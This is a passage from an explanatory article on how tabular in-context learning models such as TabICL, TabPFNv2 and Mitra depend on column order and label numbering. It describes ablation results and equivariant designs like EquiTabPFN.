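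The second stage combines the cells of each row into a single vector, and the third compares the row vectors and uses the known labels to predict the missing ones. If the second stage gives two different rows the same vector, the third cannot distinguish them. Qu and colleagues observed this on the balance-scale dataset and added RoPE to the second stage, so that a cell's effect depends on its column's position. This makes TabICL sensitive to column order, and it reduces that sensitivity by averaging over several orders.

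*TabICLv2* (2026) keeps RoPE and adds two more ways to tell columns apart. It combines each column with others chosen by their positions in the table, and it adds the known labels in the first stage. The labels help because columns with the same distribution often have different relationships with the label.

TabPFNv2 groups columns in pairs and keeps a separate representation for each pair in each row, instead of compressing the row into one vector. It gives each pair a position vector. Its layers alternate between attention across the rows of a column and attention across the columns of a row.

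Mitra also alternates between the two directions of attention, but it has no pairs or position vectors. It processes every cell with the same weights and gives each row an extra token for its label.

### Removing position from trained models

Biloš and colleagues measured the effect of column order by running the models with the columns shuffled. Across 45 datasets, the gap between the best and worst accuracy on a dataset was typically 2.7 points for TabPFNv2, 2.4 for the original TabICL and 1.5 for TabICLv2. The largest gaps were 8.0, 8.0 and 5.3 points, respectively. Each gap covers 15 runs with five different splits of the data, so some of it may come from the split rather than the column order.

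A more direct measure is how often a prediction stays the same after a shuffle. The average was 98.2% for both TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, but on one dataset about faults in printing cylinders, only 90.4% of TabPFNv2's predictions stayed the same.

Biloš and colleagues then removed position information from the trained models, without retraining them. These are the average accuracies on 49 datasets:

| Model | What they removed | Before | After |
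|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Position weights | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | Position weights and a constant vector | 85.4% | 33.8% |
| TabICLv2 | RoPE | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| Original TabICL | RoPE | 85.1% | 69.7% |

The models lose almost nothing from the first and third changes, but an arbitrary shuffle of the columns can still change either model's predictions. TabPFNv2's columns still have fixed partners, and with six columns, only 48 of the 720 possible orders keep the same three pairs. TabICLv2 becomes invariant to shifts that move columns from one end to the other, such as from ABCDEF to FABCDE, but these shifts produce only 6 of the 720 orders.

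The constant vector in the second row of the table is the same for every column, so it contains no information about order. Removing it still ruined the model, presumably because all the later layers were trained with it present. A large loss after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the position information.

The original TabICL lost 15.4 points without RoPE, apparently in part because it could no longer tell apart columns with the same distribution. In a test with 12 synthetic columns, Biloš and colleagues varied how many shared a distribution. Removing RoPE lowered accuracy by 25.5 points when none did and by 47.2 points when all did. Since accuracy fell so much even when the distributions were distinct, the model must also have come to depend on RoPE for something else. On balance-scale, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 49.3%, close to the 51.7% limit for a model that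 ignores which column each value came from.

Biloš and colleagues trained new versions of the original TabICL from scratch, with and without RoPE, using only the first phase of its usual training. Accuracy was 82.9% with RoPE and 82.1% without it, a loss of 0.8 points. Most of the 15-point loss therefore probably came from changing a model that had already learned to use RoPE.

Representation collapse should persist after retraining, because the model still has to combine each row before it uses any labels and so should still confuse columns with identical distributions. Such columns may be too rare in the benchmark to affect the average much. A developer whose data come from several identical sensors, for example, could still see a large drop in performance.

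### A test with both safeguards removed

TabICLv2 has several ways to tell columns apart, so removing one may do little because the others take over. Biloš and colleagues tested this by removing both RoPE and the grouping of columns. They used balance-scale and a similar synthetic dataset with 12 columns that all had the same distribution:

| Model | Balance-scale | 12 similar columns |
|---|---|---|
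| TabICLv2 | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| TabICLv2 without RoPE or grouping | 82.3% | 48.5% |
| TabPFNv2 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| TabPFNv2 without position weights or pairing | 89.0% | 85.5% |
| Mitra, first version | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Mitra, version 1.1 | 95.9% | 96.9% |

On the 12-column dataset, TabICLv2's accuracy fell 50 points, to little better than the roughly 47% it would get by always choosing the most common label. It did much better on balance-scale, where its accuracy stayed well above the limit for bags.

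Its early use of the labels probably explains the difference from the original TabICL. On balance-scale, a large value in either left column makes the left side more likely to go down, and a large value in either right column makes it less likely. The model can therefore use the labels to tell which columns belong to which side. It doesn't need to distinguish weight from distance, because multiplying them gives the same product in either order.

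The results for TabPFNv2 are harder to interpret. Biloš and colleagues removed the pairing by replacing the second column in each pair with zeros, which may have removed useful values along with the position information. They also didn't retrain either model, so some of the losses may again come from inputs unlike those in training.

### Why Mitra doesn't need position

Mitra's results show that a model can be invariant to column order and still tell similar columns apart. Its average accuracy on the 49 datasets was 86.0%, between TabPFNv2's and TabICLv2's. Biloš and colleagues suggest this is because Mitra uses the known labels from the first layer and never compresses a row into a single vector.

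In the three-column example, suppose the model has four labelled rows and has to predict the labels of two new ones, 110 and 011. Both contain two 1s, so they are the same bag, but their correct labels are 1 and 0 respectively.

| Labelled row | Label |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 |

In the first column, a 1 always comes with label 1 and a 0 with label 0. In the other two columns, each value comes with each label once. Attention across a row lets the model combine a cell's value with the row's label, and attention down a column lets it compare a new cell with the labelled cells in that column. The first column suggests label 1 for the row 110 and label 0 for 011, while the other two columns give no evidence either way.

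The model doesn't need this column's position to use it. If the column moved to the end in every row, its values would still match the labels. If two columns were completely interchangeable in the labelled data, even after taking the other columns into account, the model couldn't distinguish them, but the data would also give no reason to treat them differently.

Biloš and colleagues also switched off each direction of Mitra's attention in turn. Without attention across the columns of a row, accuracy on balance-scale fell from 95.4% to 45.9%, about the same as always choosing one side. Without attention across rows, it fell to 8.0%. Both directions are therefore necessary, but this experiment doesn't test the two suggested reasons separately. Mitra also differs from the other models in its training data and size, with 76 million parameters against 28 million for TabICLv2 and 7 million for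 TabPFNv2.

Avoiding compression requires more computation. In a table with 1,000 rows and 20 columns, TabICL's third stage processes 1,000 vectors, one for each row. Mitra processes 21,000 in every layer, because each row has 20 cells and a label, and it also has to run attention across rows separately for each column. Compression makes TabICL practical for very large tables, but it is also why the original version needs position information to tell similar columns apart.

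### The numbering of labels

A tabular model can also depend on how its labels are numbered. For example, software might encode red as 1 and blue as 2, or the reverse. Renumbering the labels should renumber the predictions in the same way and change nothing else, so the model should be equivariant to the numbering.

In *EquiTabPFN*, Arbel, Salinas and Hutter (2025) gave TabPFN, the predecessor of TabPFNv2, nine points on a square grid, each with a different label, and had it predict labels for 900 points across the square. When they numbered the nine labels differently, the boundaries between the predicted regions moved, although the points were the same.

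Newer models still have this problem. In Biloš and colleagues' tests, renumbering the labels left 96.7% of TabPFNv2's predictions and 97.7% of TabICLv2's unchanged. Even for Mitra, which ignores column order, only about 96% stayed the same. Mitra learns a separate vector and has a separate output for each label number, so the numbers can affect its predictions.

Arbel and colleagues prove that this dependence makes a model's average loss higher than it needs to be. Let L(f) be the loss of model f, and let f* be the model that averages f's predictions over every numbering of the labels. Then

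L(f) = L(f*) + G

where G is the equivariance gap. G is zero if f is equivariant and positive otherwise. The proof requires a strictly convex loss and data in which every numbering is equally likely.

Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 under one numbering and 0.5 under another. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.399. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.7, with a loss of 0.357, which is 0.042 lower. Training can reduce this gap, but when Arbel and colleagues retrained TabPFN, its dependence on the numbering fell slowly and was still present at the end. Averaging over all numberings would remove the dependence, but would take 3,628,800 runs for ten labels.

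Biloš and colleagues showed that asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label avoids this problem. The question "is it red?" always encodes red as yes and every other label as no, whichever number red had originally. Renumbering the labels therefore changes only the order of the questions, which the model answers separately. Their models could do this without retraining because their training already included yes-or-no tasks.

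The model in *EquiTabPFN* needs only one run. It gives each possible label its own token and processes all the tokens with the same parameters. To make a prediction, it takes a weighted average of the labels of known examples. If it gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two red examples and 0.3 to a blue one, the result is 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue. A small network then adjusts each score in the same way. Swapping the numbers assigned to red and blue only swaps their scores.

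EquiTabPFN's average AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones) was 0.893 on 30 datasets, compared with 0.891 for TabPFN. The difference was not statistically significant, so the main benefit is consistency. EquiTabPFN can also handle more labels than were in its training data, because it has no fixed list of outputs. On nine datasets with more than ten labels, its AUC was 0.951, compared with 0.942 for a random forest, the best of the older methods in that test. EquiTabPFN is still sensitive to column order, because it uses different weights for each column's values.

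Combining two kinds of invariance can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. When Biloš and colleagues retrained the original TabICL, accuracy fell by 0.3 points when they made the model equivariant to label numbering, by 0.8 when they removed RoPE, and by 2.6 when they did both. They attribute the larger drop to TabICL's late use of the labels, though they didn't train a version that used the labels earlier.

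Label order can also be meaningful. If the labels are "poor", "fair" and "good", predicting "fair" for a good product is a smaller mistake than predicting "poor". A model that treats the labels as unrelated names can't directly use this ordering. Predicting a numerical grade instead would preserve it, because the values themselves would be ordered.

### Replacing position with names and values

Whether a model needs position depends on what else identifies the rows and columns. If a column has a clear header, its position isn't needed to identify it, and a model that prefers the third column is relying on a spurious cue. TableFormer can ignore column order because it links each cell to its header.

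A football table might have two columns headed "Score", with the home team's first by convention. If both columns contain similar numbers, a model that ignores column order can't tell which team won. Renaming the columns "Home score" and "Away score" before the model reads the table solves the problem.

If the two columns also have the same contents, the tie is harmless because either column gives the same value. This was the case for the few TableFormer answers that changed on SQA.

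When columns have no headers, known labels can often distinguish them instead, as in Mitra. If there are no labels either, software could give each column a random vector and use it in every row. This would distinguish even columns with identical distributions, but a different set of vectors could produce a different answer. The software could make the result repeatable by storing each vector with its column, so that the column keeps the same vector when the columns are reordered.
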